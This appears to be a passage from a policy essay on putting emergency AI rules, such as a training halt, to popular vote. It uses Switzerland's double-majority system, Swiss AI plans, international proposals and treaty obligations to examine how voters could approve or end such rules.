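Australia's constitution would suit the Swiss test better than any of these. Australians can amend it with a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. They could add a temporary power over AI, and the courts would have to respect it. But they have approved only 8 of 45 proposed amendments, so an Australian government could not expect the Swiss approval rate. Irish voters also amend their constitution by referendum, and several American AI companies serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries. However, European law would limit what Ireland could restrict on its own.

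### Switzerland's own plans

Switzerland had no general AI law in late 2026. According to the Federal Office of Communications' page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government wants to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, change existing laws sector by sector, and leave much of the rest to voluntary commitments. A draft act should go out for consultation in spring 2027, with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. In *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Lenz & Staehelin had expected the draft by the end of 2026 and noted that ratifying the convention could itself lead to a referendum.

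None of this amounts to an emergency AI rule. The convention excludes most research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, so it would hardly affect a training run inside a company.

The government also wants little international governance of AI. In July 2026 the minister Albert Rösti welcomed such governance if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). Many legislators want more. National Council members from every parliamentary group asked for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027 (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed using the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. The government opposed their motion in November, although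 it shared part of the concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

A Swiss training halt would bind almost nobody. The halt in the earlier example starts at 10²⁷ operations, about 160 times what it took to train the first version of Apertus, the best-known Swiss model. Public research institutes trained that version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, that took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ibrahim (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, expected the makers of Apertus to improve it during 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have research staff in Zurich, but the companies could move the work elsewhere.

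A rule on selling or using AI would reach more companies, since every developer with Swiss customers would have to obey it. But Switzerland has only about nine million residents, and a developer might stop serving them. Swiss votes would therefore do little to make frontier AI safer, though other countries could copy the procedure.

### Voters and the people at risk

A country with frontier developers would be voting on a danger to everyone. In the earlier example of severe harm, a halt costs 10 units a year and prevents 200 units of expected harm if the danger is real. If the whole cost fell on Americans and the harm fell evenly on the world, Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity, would bear all 10 units of the cost but only 8 of the 200 units of harm. If they knew the danger was real but thought only of themselves, they would end the halt, and everybody else would lose 192 units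 of protection.

Many voters do care about people abroad, so the outcome need not be this bad. Presidents and legislatures face the same problem, since they answer to the same electorate, but governments can bargain with each other. If Japan and Canada offered to adopt the same halt or share its costs, an American government could change its position within a week, whereas voters can only accept or reject the text in front of them. The mismatch can also work in the other direction, since a country might vote to keep a halt that delays medicines for people elsewhere.

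Other countries may also have relied on the rule. Suppose Canada decides not to write its own testing law because the United States already tests every model that Canadians use. If American voters then end the rule, Canada would have only 94 days to replace it before it lapses, as in the example of the training halt. Canadian officials would have no vote and perhaps no warning beyond opinion polls.

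The country that votes also leaves out some of its own residents. More than a quarter of the people living in Switzerland are foreign citizens, who cannot vote in federal referendums, though Swiss citizens abroad can. An American engineer in Zurich, for example, could not vote on a Swiss AI rule.

Giving a vote to everyone affected is hardly practical. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Smaller steps could still help. The official booklet could include a page on the rule's effects abroad, written by the independent reviewer after hearing from other governments. The law could also require the government to tell other countries the vote's date six months ahead, so that they could prepare a replacement.

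### What a double majority does

A double majority protects small regions from large ones. In the vote of June 2021 the Covid-19 Act needed only a popular majority, though most cantons approved it too. The results by canton in Office fédéral de la statistique's *Loi fédérale sur les bases légales des ordonnances du Conseil fédéral* show how far the two counts differed:

| Result | Cantons | Cantonal votes | Valid ballots |
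|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 full, 2 half | 17 | 2,934,054 |
| No | 4 full, 4 half | 6 | 282,418 |

The cantons that rejected the act had 26 per cent of the cantonal votes but cast less than 9 per cent of the ballots. Uri cast 16,811 ballots and Zurich cast 559,109, but their cantonal votes counted equally.

The cantonal majority was also more fragile than it looks, because six cantons had yes shares between 56.9 and 58.0 per cent. If support had been lower by the same amount in every canton, the result would have changed abruptly:

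| Fall in support everywhere | National yes share | Cantonal votes in favour | Result with a double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 17 | Passes |
| 7 points | 53.2% | 15 | Passes |
| 7.8 points | 52.4% | 11 | Fails |

An act with 52.4 per cent of the national vote would therefore have failed. An AI rule could fail in the same way, since the earlier rough guess was that a rule starting with 64 per cent support would finish with 48 to 54 per cent.

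Such conflicts are rare. Swissinfo's *Reconciling majority and minority interests* counts nine cases in 585 votes in which the people said yes and the cantons no. A tenth followed in November 2020, on an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. It won 50.7 per cent of the vote but only 8.5 cantonal votes. Most of the people it was meant to protect lived outside Switzerland and could not vote on it, and most people at risk from AI would likewise have no vote on emergency rules.

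One proposed reform would let an initiative pass without a majority of cantons if more than 55 per cent of voters approved it. It would not have changed the result in 2020 or in the example with 52.4 per cent.

In the United States, a similar rule would require a majority of the 50 states. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, which has about 12 per cent of the population but would have 2 per cent of the state votes. Suppose 70 per cent of Californians rejected a halt to AI training to protect local jobs, and 53 per cent of voters in every other state approved it. The halt would win 50.2 per cent of the national vote and 49 of the 50 states. California's voters would nearly defeat the halt in the national vote, but their state's single vote would not change the result in the count of states.

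That may seem unfair to Californians, who would lose the most jobs. But giving California a veto because the industry is there would let one state decide on a worldwide risk.

Requiring a majority of states would help a company that campaigned well in the small ones. The 25 smallest states have about 16 per cent of the American population, and if all of them voted no, the halt would fail. With bare majorities in each, roughly 8 per cent of voters could block it, similar to the 9 per cent of Swiss voters who could in theory block an amendment. In practice a company would never win only the smallest states, but it could concentrate its advertising on a few million undecided people there. For an AI rule, a simple national majority is probably better, unless the country's constitution requires more.

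### Three international proposals

If a single electorate is too small for a worldwide risk, governments could agree on common rules. In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of highly capable AI, according to Reich (2026), in *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI*. Three more specific proposals followed in November:

| Proposal | Main content | Timetable | Participants |
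|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Within a year | Potentially all UN members |
| "Manchester Compact", 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Potentially all G20 members |

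The Paris Call is the only one that anyone has signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). One advantage over a national law is that a company's promise does not lapse when voters end a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on sharing alerts after a no vote, though they could also stop at any time.

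António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has the most ambitious timetable, calling for the world to agree on AI oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). That deadline will probably be hard to meet. The Council of Europe's AI convention took 27 months from a committee receiving its mandate in June 2022 to opening for signature in September 2024, according to the Bundesamt für Justiz. The UN has four times as many members as the Council of Europe, and they disagree more.

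Burnham's plan, announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), looks more promising because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and a compact between them would cover nearly all frontier developers. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so a country could join and then drop its rules after a popular vote without breaking international law.

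### If voters end a rule that a treaty requires

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If a treaty required every member to halt large training runs, a country would still be bound by it after its voters had rejected the national rule and the rule had lapsed. The country would then have to withdraw from the treaty, pass another law to comply with it, or break it.

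Switzerland faced a similar conflict after February 2014, when 50.3 per cent of voters approved an initiative for immigration quotas. The quotas would have violated its free movement agreement with the European Union. In December 2016 parliament passed a much milder law, which gave local job seekers an advantage in occupations with high unemployment, and the agreement remained in force. The initiative's supporters said that parliament had ignored the vote. Parliament could soften the initiative because putting it into practice required a law. If an emergency AI rule lapsed after a no vote, parliament would have no rule left to soften, and the renewal ban would soon limit its ability to pass a similar one.

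A treaty could also still bind a country after its domestic rule had lapsed. In the example of the training halt, voters reject the rule on 28 November 2027 and it lapses on 1 March 2028. If the treaty required a year's notice and the government gave it the day after the vote, the country would remain bound until 29 November 2028 and would be in breach for almost nine months.

A treaty could let a member leave on 90 days' notice after a popular vote, which would respect the voters but give other countries little time to react. It could instead require a result, such as independent testing of dangerous models, and let each country choose its own law. Voters could then end a training halt, and their government could still meet the obligation with a milder rule.

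Holding a vote on the treaty itself would be more honest. Under Article 140 of the constitution, Swiss voters and cantons must already approve membership of organisations for collective security or supranational communities. A country could put the AI treaty and the emergency rule on the same ballot, with the notice period printed beside both. Voters would then know before approving them that they could not end the rule at once, and if they rejected both, the country would not have joined a treaty it could not keep.
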